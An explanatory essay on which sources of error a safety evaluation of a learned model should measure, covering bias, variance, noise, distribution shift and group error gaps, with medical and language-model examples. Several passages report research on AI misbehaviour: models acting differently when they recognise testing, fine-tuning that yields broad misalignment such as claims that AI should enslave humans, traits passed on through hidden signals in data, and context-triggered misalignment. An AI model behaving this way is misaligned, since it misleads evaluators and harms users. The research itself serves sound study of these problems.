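# Which sources of error a safety evaluation of a learned model should measure

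## How a learned model can be wrong

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect examples, choose a general form for the program, and run an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from blood tests is a learned model. So is a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, which developers fit to a vast amount of text so that it can generate new text.

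Learned models make mistakes for different reasons. The training examples may describe the wrong people, or too few of them. The outcome may depend partly on chance. Conditions may have changed since the developers collected their data. A safety evaluation is a set of tests meant to show how often and how badly a model will fail in use, usually before anyone relies on it. Evaluators have little time and money for these tests, so they have to choose which source of error to measure first, and they disagree about which.

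### Training, testing and deployment

Developers meet data at three points. They fit the model to a training sample. They check it on a test sample, for which they know the right answers but which played no part in the fitting. After release comes deployment, when the model handles cases whose right answers nobody has yet. (A doctor who already knew which patients had sepsis would have no use for the prediction.)

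Developers usually shuffle one dataset and set part of it aside for testing. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from deployment. A random split generally gives the training and test samples the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input and outcome occurs equally often in both, apart from chance differences. The cases in deployment may come from a different population. The test score therefore measures how well the model does on new cases from the original population, which may differ from how well it does in deployment.

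Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had blood samples from patients, but samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so it asked students on a university campus to donate instead. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other factors unrelated to the disease. Testing the model on a random fifth of the samples held back from training would not have revealed the problem, because those samples would also have come from students and patients. The errors would have appeared when the model was used on healthy older men.

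Using a model can itself make the population it is applied to differ from the one it was trained on. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy than before.

Evaluators often test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, written or collected for the purpose, rather than on a sample of the training data. Training text, benchmark questions and users' requests can then come from three different populations. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication by the US standards institute, separates two things a benchmark score might measure, accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.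 The second is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen, so a clear difference between two models on the benchmark may not be clear across the wider universe. Even the wider measure covers only questions similar to those on the benchmark, which may not be the questions users ask.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right, but a safety evaluation has to support a broader claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defines such an evaluation as an inference from performance on a test to behaviour under deployment conditions that the test did not include. Kaur argues that this inference holds only if the test has enough trials to tell a real difference from luck, its inputs represent those of deployment, and a pass reflects a lasting property of the model,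 so that the model would also pass on questions the testers never thought of. A developer can calculate an accuracy score correctly even when the test meets none of these conditions.

The score also counts different kinds of failure the same way. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose two agents each complete an average of 70% of ten tasks. The first always completes the same seven and fails the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of completing each task on any run. If both agents run five times, the first completes seven tasks on all five runs, but the second completes fewer than two on all five, on average, since 0.7⁵ is about 0.17. A company can avoid giving the first agent the three tasks it fails, but it can't prevent the second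 agent's failures this way. The score also leaves out severity, since an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database each count as one failure.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of reliability (consistency, robustness and the ability to predict one's own failures) barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary. The set of benchmarks was small, and the trend does not include models released in 2026. The arithmetic in the example of the two agents above shows, independently of these findings, that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model.

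### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a standard way to split a model's error into parts. It is easiest to follow for a model that predicts a number, such as a patient's recovery score between 0 and 100 after an operation.

Patients with the same recorded inputs (age, operation and blood results) have different actual scores, but the scores of all such patients have a true mean. If the developers trained the model many times, each time on a fresh training set of the same size from the same population, each version would predict a slightly different score for these patients, and those predictions would also have an average.

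- *Bias* is the distance between the average prediction and the true mean. It is systematic error, and repeating the training does not remove it.
- *Variance* is the average squared distance of the single predictions from their own average. Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2018), in *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications*, quote a description of it as how much the algorithm's guess "bounces around" from one training set to the next.
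- *Noise* is the average squared distance of the patients' actual scores from their true mean. No model can predict this part from the inputs it has.

Write Y for a patient's actual score, μ for the true mean, ŷ for the prediction of one trained model, and m for the average prediction over all the retrainings. The error on one patient breaks into three pieces:

Y − ŷ = (Y − μ) + (μ − m) + (m − ŷ)

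Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average out to zero, because Y − μ and m − ŷ each average zero and a new patient's luck has no connection with the luck of the training set. Only the squares survive:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the patients' scores have a true mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the model's predictions have a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 2 across retrainings. Then the expected squared error is (50 − 47)² + 2² + 5² = 9 + 4 + 25 = 38.

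The sum shows what each repair could achieve. If the developers train four versions on four independent training sets and average the predictions, the variance drops from 4 to 1 and the total from 38 to 35. If they remove the bias instead, the total drops to 29. A perfect model with the same inputs would still score 25. More training data mostly helps with variance; as Smith and colleagues note, bias stays more stable as the data grow. Their illustration is a program that can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes of a graph, when the true boundary is an ellipse. It will never get the boundary exactly right, however many points it has. (The textbook rule that a more flexible model has less bias and more variance holds less neatly for very large neural networks, and Gruber and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why.)

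Bad labels also cause bias, even when the labelling mistakes are random. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and labellers get one in ten of the ill patients and one in ten of the healthy patients wrong. They will correctly mark 9% of all patients as ill and wrongly mark another 9% as ill, so a model that fits these labels will estimate the risk at 18%. Adding a million records with the same mistakes will only narrow the uncertainty around 18%. Gruber and colleagues show that equal rates of random error in both directions cancel only when exactly half the cases are truly ill.

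Noise, often called "irreducible" error, is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so what counts as noise depends on what the developers recorded. If half of the patients in the earlier example smoke, smokers average 46 and non-smokers 54, and nobody recorded who smokes, that difference accounts for 16 of the 25 points of noise. Adding smoking to the inputs would reduce the noise to 9.

An evaluator who measures an error of 38 can't tell from that number how much comes from bias, variance or noise. Estimating the variance requires retraining the model, and separating bias from noise requires knowing the true mean, which nobody knows outside of simulations. Smith and colleagues therefore combine bias and noise. The three parts add up to the total for squared error on numerical predictions, but for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, researchers still dispute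 how to define them. The decomposition is better treated there as a way of thinking about error than as a formula for calculating it.

In newspapers and courtrooms, "bias" usually means that a model treats some groups worse than others. A model can be biased in this sense without being statistically biased, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that predicts three points too low for every patient has a statistical bias but treats all groups alike. A model that is right on average for both men and women, but whose predictions scatter far more widely for women, has no statistical bias but is still worse for women. It is safer to use *bias* only for systematic error and to call unequal error between groups a *group gap*. Computing the decomposition separately for each group can show which part of the error causes the gap.

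### When the distribution shifts

The retrainings in the thought experiment all drew on one population. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that the developers built or tested the model on and the one it meets in use. To sort shifts into kinds, let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X,Y), the frequency of each combination, splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

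P(X) is how often each input occurs. P(Y|X), read as "Y given X", is how often each outcome follows a given input.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In the textbook's example, developers train a program to sort photographs of cats and dogs, then give it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data included no drawings. Developers can partly correct for a covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new cases. This doesn't work if the training set has no such examples, as when it contains only photographs and the new cases are cartoons.

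In a *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes. People in different parts of the United States have different names for the same soft drink, so a program that learned the word in one region will use the wrong one in another. Expert judgement can vary in the same way. Gruber and colleagues report a study in which specialists assigned occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Specialists from different institutes agreed 57% of the time, and two from the same institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute. The inputs may not change at all in a concept shift, in which case an evaluator can detect it only by collecting new labels.

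*Label shift* uses the other factorization, P(Y) × P(X|Y). The frequency of each outcome changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For example, influenza causes the same fever and cough in July as in January, but fewer people have it in July. Suppose 80% of people with influenza have these symptoms, as do 10% of people without it. In a month when 20% of a clinic's visitors have influenza, a visitor with the symptoms has a 67% chance of having it. In a month when 2% of visitors have influenza, that chance is 14%.

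When a virus becomes more or less common, the probability that someone with a cough has it, P(Y|X), changes even if the virus and its symptoms stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) makes the general point that a change in how common an outcome is also changes the relation between input and outcome. A researcher who reports a shift in P(Y|X) may therefore have found a real change in that relation, or just a change in how common the outcome is.

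An unrecorded variable can have the same effect. If the model of recovery scores is used in a hospital where 80% of the patients smoke, the true mean for the same recorded inputs is 47.6 instead of 50. The model's average prediction happens to be 47, so its bias nearly vanishes and its error falls. In a hospital where only 20% smoke, the true mean is 52.4, the bias grows to 5.4, and the expected squared error rises from 38 to about 52. The model and the effect of smoking on recovery are the same in all three hospitals.

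### The same person twice, the same model twice

Two blood pressure readings taken ten minutes apart from the same person will usually differ, even though the person's health hasn't changed. This variation between repeated measurements of one person, when nothing relevant has changed, is called within-individual variability. When it affects the outcome that a model should predict, it is noise in the sense above. When it affects an input, it also becomes noise, though less obviously, because people with the same recorded reading can have different usual pressures. A reading of 140 may come from someone whose usual pressure is 130 or someone whose usual pressure is 150, and their outcomes differ accordingly. Gruber and colleagues derive this extra noise term formally. Averaging several readings per person reduces it.

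Language models also vary from run to run. Developers usually have them pick each next word partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. This variance is separate from the variance between training sets and much easier to measure, because it requires only repeating the question, not retraining the model. NIST splits the variation in benchmark results into variation between questions and variation within each question. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. But on the table problems, their results varied less across attempts at the same question and more between questions than on the logic problems, a difference the average doesn't show.

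### Where to start measuring

There are serious arguments for starting with each of four sources of error. Some evaluators would first examine the training population, because a model fits badly where its data were sparse or wrong. Others would first repeat measurements on the same person and the same model, because nobody can tell whether a difference between groups or versions is real without knowing how much results vary by themselves. Others would start with shift in deployment, since a model can pass every test on the old population and fail on the new one. Still others would search for rare and severe failures, which may do most of the harm and which a test of a few hundred cases will probably miss. Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions of fact: whether differences between populations are larger than variation within individuals, whether a model that gets worse after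 deployment does so because the inputs changed or because their relation to the outcome changed, and whether tests before release predict behaviour after it. The last question has become harder to answer for language models, because some of them recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation.

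## The case for examining the training population first

A learned model will make mistakes about people whom its training data leave out, describe badly or label wrongly. A test sample from the same data will have the same faults, so the blood-test startup could not have found its problem by testing on more students. Evaluators should therefore start with the data and ask whom the developers sampled, what they recorded about each person and what they had the model predict.

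Medical research has examples of problems with both the training population and its labels. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, note that models trained only on adults' chest X-rays do poorly on children's, because disease looks different in children. They also describe a widely used set of 112,120 X-rays that software labeled by picking keywords out of radiologists' reports. Later researchers found that errors in these labels can make models worse. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, used the records of US military veterans. If they had relied on the diagnosis codes, nearly half of their cancer labels would have been false, a problem they attribute largely to billing incentives. They therefore counted only cases that a cancer registry had confirmed.

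The argument is most precise when applied to differences in accuracy between groups, where it originated with Chen, Johansson and Sontag's *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). At the time, researchers who found that a model was less accurate for one group usually constrained the model until the errors matched, which could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues proposed first finding out what the data lacked.

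### Splitting each group's error

They start with a measure of error, such as the share of wrong predictions or the share of real cases that the model misses, and calculate it for each group. The group gap is the difference. Since any one training set may be unlucky, they average over many training sets of the same size. Each group's error then splits into the familiar parts, and so does the gap between groups 0 and 1:

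error of a group = noise + bias + variance

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

A difference in bias means that the form of the model suits one group better than the other. A straight line, for example, may fit most members of one group well and most members of the other badly. The remedy is a different or more flexible model. A difference in variance usually means that the developers had fewer examples of one group, or that its members vary more, and the remedy is to collect more examples. A difference in noise means that the recorded inputs contain less information about the outcome in one group than in the other. Neither more examples of the same kind nor a better model will fix that, so the developers have to measure something new.

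The differences can also offset each other, so a small gap does not prove that the data serve both groups well. Suppose group 0 has 10 points more error from noise than group 1 but 8 points less from variance. The gap is only 2 points. If the developers then collect enough data to eliminate the variance, predictions will improve for both groups, but the gap will grow to 10 points.

The parts are less intuitive for yes-or-no outcomes. If a patient has a 30% chance of dying, the best prediction is survival, which will be wrong 30% of the time. If 80% of the retrained models predict survival, the average error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, and the models that disagree with the majority add to it. If only 20% predict survival, the error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%, and the models in the minority make the better prediction. Chen and colleagues follow a definition by the computer scientist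 Pedro Domingos, which counts variance as negative wherever the majority of retrained models is wrong and adjusts the weight of the noise in a similar way. The parts then add up to the total, but reducing the variance no longer lowers the error for every patient.

Most importantly, if noise differs between two groups, no model can close the gap in error between them unless the developers add information or accept some bias or variance. The gap can be zero only if differences in bias and variance offset the difference in noise, and the best possible model has no bias or variance.

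In the earlier example of recovery scores, half of the patients smoked, nobody recorded it, and the noise was 25. Call all the patients in that example group A, and suppose that nobody in a second group, B, smokes, so its noise is only 9. A perfect model that knew each patient's group would have an error of 25 for A and 9 for B. Without new information, the developers could close the gap only by making the predictions for B worse, for instance by adding 4 points to each one, which would raise the error by 4² = 16. This would not help group A. If the hospital recorded smoking instead, the noise in A would fall to 9 and the gap would vanish. Some methods for equalizing error deliberately randomize some of the predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

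An evaluator with only one dataset can estimate the variance by retraining the model on random resamples of it. Bias and noise remain hard to separate, but comparing two models on the same data partly avoids this problem. At least for squared error, the noise is the same for both models, so any difference between their errors must come from bias or variance.

This split does not isolate the data, because bias and variance also depend on the learning algorithm and the sample size. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, remove the model from the question. They take the true probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs and ask whether its average differs between groups. A university without admissions software could use this to check whether the application materials it relies on put one group at a disadvantage. Any accurate model built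 from the same data will reproduce such a difference. But the measure compares how often each group gets the positive outcome, which may differ because of real differences in need or risk, so it cannot replace a comparison of errors.

### Would more data help?

Chen and colleagues answer this with learning curves. They train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error against the number of examples, n. For many algorithms, once n is large enough, the curve has the form

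error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here α and β describe how the error falls as the amount of data grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. This remaining error consists of the noise and any bias that more data cannot remove.

Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.10 for two groups, one with 10,000 examples and one with 100. The large group has an error of 12% and the small one 30%. The whole gap comes from sample size, and 9,900 more examples of the small group would remove it. If the small group's δ were 0.25 instead, its error would start at 45% and fall to 27% with the extra examples. More examples could never bring it below 25%, so the developers would have spent their money on the wrong remedy.

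An evaluator can draw such curves without knowing the true noise, which makes them the most practical part of the method. However, the first term dominates the curve at realistic sample sizes, so δ is hard to estimate accurately by extrapolation. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they knew the true noise.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first contained census records of 32,561 people, and the model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year without receiving gender as an input. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, but it wrongly classed 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women as high earners. Overall, it had a higher error rate for men, although men were two thirds of the sample.

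Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between women and men in missed high earners by 40%. By extrapolation, unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false alarms, so more data would not narrow the gap in false alarms. The researchers then found that the gap was widest among managers and executives, who made up 12% of the sample. In this group the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. This broad job category probably covers more variation in pay among women than among men, and splitting it up might help.

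The second dataset held the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model used the first 48 hours of notes to predict who would die in hospital. It was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, even though White patients made up about 71%. It was least accurate for patients in the category "Other". Death rates explain only part of this. A program that predicted survival for everybody would be wrong for 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 18.4% of those in "Other", the shares who died. But Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, and the model's errors for them still differed widely.

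The differences were largest among patients with certain diseases. For those with cancer, the error was 12.3% for Hispanic, 18.5% for White, 21.6% for Asian and 25.4% for Black patients, and 30.2% for "Other". Chen and colleagues describe this as accuracy that varies by as much as 20%, though the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 18 percentage points. The lowest rate is based on few people, because the dataset included only 832 Hispanic patients across all illnesses. Enlarging the training set did not reliably reduce the error for cancer patients, and the researchers recommended collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories instead.

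The book reviews gave the opposite result. The model predicted the star ratings of 13,244 reviews from their text, and 18% of the reviews were of books by women. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The learning curves suggested that the noise was practically equal for the two groups. The researchers then fixed the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the same number. As they added reviews, the error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men.

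This last test comes close to an experiment on the make-up of the training data, since the algorithm and the men's reviews stayed the same. But the total number of reviews grew along with the share written by women, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues conclude that collecting more samples is "often sufficient" to improve fairness. Their results for cancer patients suggest that an evaluator shouldn't assume this, and can tell whether more samples would help only by drawing the curves.

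### Small groups and large errors

Developers often skip that step and attribute a performance gap between groups to the number of people from each group in the training data. The pancreatic cancer model of Zheng and colleagues is a good test of that explanation. They trained it on the diagnoses and prescriptions of 210,848 veterans, 18,126 of whom had developed the cancer, and tested it on 987,693 others, 1,300 of whom had. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the cancer than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for predictions a year ahead.

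| Group | Cancer cases in the development data | Cancer cases in the evaluation data | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11,479 | 839 | 0.901 (0.897–0.904) |
| Black | 3,038 | 221 | 0.870 (0.860–0.880) |
| Men | 17,621 | 1,255 | 0.892 (0.888–0.896) |
| Women | 505 | 45 | 0.900 (0.883–0.913) |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences to the uneven representation of groups in the data. This explanation fits the direction of the difference by race but not by sex. The development data contained six times as many Black patients with cancer as women with cancer, yet the model ranked women by risk slightly more accurately than it ranked men. It did worse for women on a second measure, the ratio of observed cancers to the number expected from age and sex alone among the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risk. This ratio was higher for men than for women and higher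 for White than for Black patients.

We can conclude little from either result for women, because the evaluation included only 45 women with cancer. The published interval for their AUROC looks narrow for so few cases. A standard approximation that counts each patient once gives a margin of about ±0.06 for women and ±0.03 for Black patients. The gap of 0.031 between Black and White patients is therefore also less certain than the table suggests. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* that when a subgroup is too small for a stable estimate, the lack of a significant difference is no evidence that the model is safe for that subgroup.

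If the racial gap is real, it may have other causes. Zheng and colleagues mention that access to insurance and care affects what ends up in a patient's record. Sparse records would add noise, and the remedy would then be better records rather than more Black patients in the training data. The AUROC also depends on the mix of people within a group. Patients are easier to rank correctly when many of them are young and at almost no risk than when all are elderly and ill.

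Plotting learning curves for each group and retraining the model with equal numbers of Black and White patients would both help decide between these explanations. Zheng and colleagues leave fixing the gaps to future work, and suggest that developers could train a separate model for each group. Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary work, and it made errors worse for both groups because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group's.

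### When the prediction target is wrong

A developer can sample everyone fairly, record everything accurately and still build a harmful model by having it predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is a program for managing population health, which Obermeyer and colleagues investigated and Lee and colleagues recount. Health systems used it to choose patients for additional care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on caring for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. The program therefore gave Black patients lower risk scores, and fewer of them qualified for the additional care.

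A balanced sample would not have solved this. Suppose that, at a given level of illness, White patients cost an average of $10,000 a year and Black patients $8,000, and that the program admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. The developers collect a million records from each group, including past bills, which let the model predict both averages correctly. It will then admit the White patients and turn away equally ill Black patients, and more data will make it do so more consistently.

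The decomposition by group would not reveal the problem either, because it measures error against the recorded outcome. A model can predict cost equally accurately for both groups but predict need less accurately for one of them. Chen and colleagues knew of this limit and left historical bias in labels out of the scope of their work. To detect the problem, an evaluator needs a second measure of the outcome, such as the number of chronic illnesses, and has to compare the model's scores for equally ill patients from different groups.

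Measuring devices can cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues cite pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, whose errors differ between racial groups. If developers use the readings as the correct answers, the model will learn the device's errors, and testing it against more readings from the same device won't reveal them.

The Obermeyer case is the strongest support for examining the data first. No amount of retesting or checking for changes after release would have revealed the fault unless someone asked what the outcome column measured.

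### Narrow fine-tuning of language models

A language model learns from text written by countless people, so it has no training population in the sense that a hospital model does. Its developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Research on emergent misalignment shows that a few thousand examples about a single subject can affect the model's behavior far beyond that subject.

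Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. When the researchers asked it questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers contained claims that AI should enslave humans, harmful or illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology or similar content. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

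The controls made this an experiment on the training data. Models fine-tuned in nearly the same way on secure code did not behave similarly. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The two insecure-code datasets had the same answers and differed only in the requests. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. An evaluator who only counted topics would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

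The form of the test questions also mattered. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python programs, which resembled the training examples, the rate of misaligned answers rose in all the models trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked the same questions in plain English. The researchers also found the effect in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so assistant training cannot be the cause. They advise caution about the exact rates for that model because they had to embed the questions in code, where an insecure program is sometimes also a hostile answer.

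Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. It is less clear whether the data have to be harmful. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports an experiment that fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences, then put eight questions to each model 150 times. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.88%), and after training on scatological ones, 47 of 1,039 (4.52%). Another team had found 4.01% after training on misaligned code. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of anything malicious in the training set, although these are separate experiments and don't show that harmless data do as much damage as harmful data.

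Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest controlled comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned each of eight models on each of thirteen datasets known for producing the effect, using the same settings throughout. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. They used 3,202 test items to test for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the subject of the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so has not generalized.

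The control models showed almost no misalignment, so the change was caused by the answers in the training data, not by the subject or the act of fine-tuning. This is compatible with the results in *Position*, because the controls contained ordinary good answers rather than strange tastes. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a dataset has done. But they trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between datasets may be luck.

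*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that an evaluator can miss a problem by inspecting only the content of training data. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could also become misaligned, although nobody reading the remaining numbers would have found a reason to reject them. An evaluator therefore needs to know where training data came from, including which model generated it, as well as what it contains.

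Adding good data does not reliably correct the effects of bad data. The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) included mixing insecure code with helpful, harmless examples, and training on such examples afterwards. Such remedies can leave a model that behaves well on the usual test questions but badly when a certain context triggers it. An evaluator would have little reason to try questions that resemble code without knowing that the training data included insecure code.

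### Which groups' opinions a model reproduces

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model that has already been trained, so they provide little evidence about the effects of its original training text. One indirect way to examine those effects is to test how well a model reproduces the views of different people. This is also of practical interest because some researchers want to use language models in place of survey respondents.

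da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, compared models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They used four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided the respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, described each group to the model, and had it answer as a member. They then calculated three scores:

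- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real answers and the model's answers for it.
- *Adaptability* compares how far apart the groups are in the model's answers and in the survey. It is 1 if the typical distances are equal, and lower if the model makes the groups either too similar or too different.
- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the model's answers.

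The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three values, so high values on two of them can't make up for a very low value on the third.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking, the median accuracy was 0.832 and the median structure 0.060. Even with perfect adaptability, those values would give an overall score of only 0.37. But a baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the survey's average answer was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. When models exaggerated the differences between groups, they usually got the pattern of those differences wrong. Of nine such cases among the unmodified models, only one had a structure correlation above 0.1.

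The researchers also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning six models on German or Mexican respondents' answers to other questions in the survey. Fine-tuning on Mexican answers brought the models closer to the average Mexican answer, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall score within Mexico fell by 0.010. This is probably because the target answers came from national totals, which contain no information about how Mexicans differ from one another. In a smaller trial, da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned one model on answers from separate subgroups, and structure remained its weak point, so more detailed data may not be enough either.

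The study has clear limits as evidence about training populations. The researchers did not vary the original training text, so they can't say whether the missing structure comes from who wrote it or from a later stage of development. They also asked every question in English and covered only five countries. The study does show that a model can match a population's average while misrepresenting most of the groups within it. The model would have passed a check against national averages alone.

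### Are representative data enough?

Even a large random sample of the people who will use the model can contain too few people from small groups, because it reproduces the proportions of the population. In the learning-curve example, 10,000 people from one group and 100 from another would be a representative sample of a population in which the second group makes up about 1%, yet the error was 12% for the first group and 30% for the second.

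Some groups are harder to learn than others, so using equal numbers of examples from each group is not the answer either. Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, asked how much a model can improve if only the mix of groups in its training data changes and the learning algorithm stays the same. They showed that the best trade-off between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off group requires sampling underrepresented groups more heavily than their share of the population. Whether a group counts as underrepresented depends on how hard it is to learn as well as on its size. On the learning curve, if α is 4 for one group and 2 for another, and β is 0.5 for both, the first group needs four times as many examples to reach the same error. This might partly explain why the veterans' model did no visibly worse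 on women with so few cases, although nobody has tested that.

Some faults would remain under any sampling plan. A random sample of cancer patients would still lack the laboratory results, and a random sample of medical bills would still measure spending. In the fine-tuning experiments, 6,000 examples were enough to change the behaviour of a model whose earlier training data were vastly larger, so a subset's share of the training data is a poor guide to its influence. A sample can also represent one hospital or year but not the next, which would be a distribution shift.

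Developers can't rely on a model's own uncertainty to show where its training data were thin. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of 5,000 points, in which each of two minority groups had fewer than five. A neural network with ordinary training was highly confident even in regions with no data. When they also trained the network to predict whether a point belonged to an underrepresented group, its uncertainty was appropriately high outside the areas with plenty of data. That training needs group labels, or estimates of them based on models' errors on points they weren't trained on. The simplest estimate uses a single model's error, which doesn't distinguish rare points from noisy ones.

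## The case for repeating measurements on the same person and the same model

An evaluator has to measure the same thing more than once to tell a rare case from a noisy one. Most evaluations don't do this. A hospital dataset usually holds one set of blood results per patient, and a safety benchmark usually puts each question to a model once. Each result is one draw from the range of results that the same patient or model could have given. An evaluator who sees only one draw can't tell how wide that range is, and will overstate what the test has shown.

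Measuring more people once each doesn't separate the differences between people from the variation within each person. Suppose a million people each have their blood pressure taken once, and the readings have a standard deviation of 17. People's usual pressures might have a standard deviation of 15, and repeated readings of one person a standard deviation of 8, since 15² + 8² = 17². The million readings would look the same if those two numbers were swapped. Second readings from a few hundred people would be enough to show which is which. The difference between two readings of one person, taken minutes apart, has twice the variance of a single reading around that person's usual pressure. If the squared differences average 128, the variance within a person is 64 and the standard deviation is 8.

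Every comparison between groups, hospitals or versions of a model depends on knowing how much results vary between repeated measurements, which is the best reason to measure this variation first. A gap of three points means little if repeating the measurement on the same person with the same model could change the result by that much.

### Biological and analytical variation

In laboratory medicine, a person's results on a blood test scatter around their usual value. *Biological variation* is the part of the scatter that arises in the body, as when white cell count rises and falls from day to day. *Analytical variation* arises in the instrument, which gives slightly different results for the same tube of blood. Fasting, exercise and sample handling add further variation, which laboratories try to control. To separate biological from analytical variation, researchers take blood from the same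 people on several occasions and test every sample at least twice. Differences between tests of the same sample are analytical, and the rest of the scatter is biological.

Laboratories express both as a coefficient of variation, or CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The two combine as squares:

total CV = √(analytical CV² + biological CV²)

Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, collected analytical and biological CVs from studies of healthy people. For white blood cells, the analytical CV is 1.9% and the biological CV is 11.1%, for a total of 11.3%. If a healthy person's usual count is 8 billion cells per litre, the standard deviation is 0.9 billion, and 95% of readings will fall between about 6.2 and 9.8 billion. Two readings can differ by 2.5 billion without any change in the person's health.

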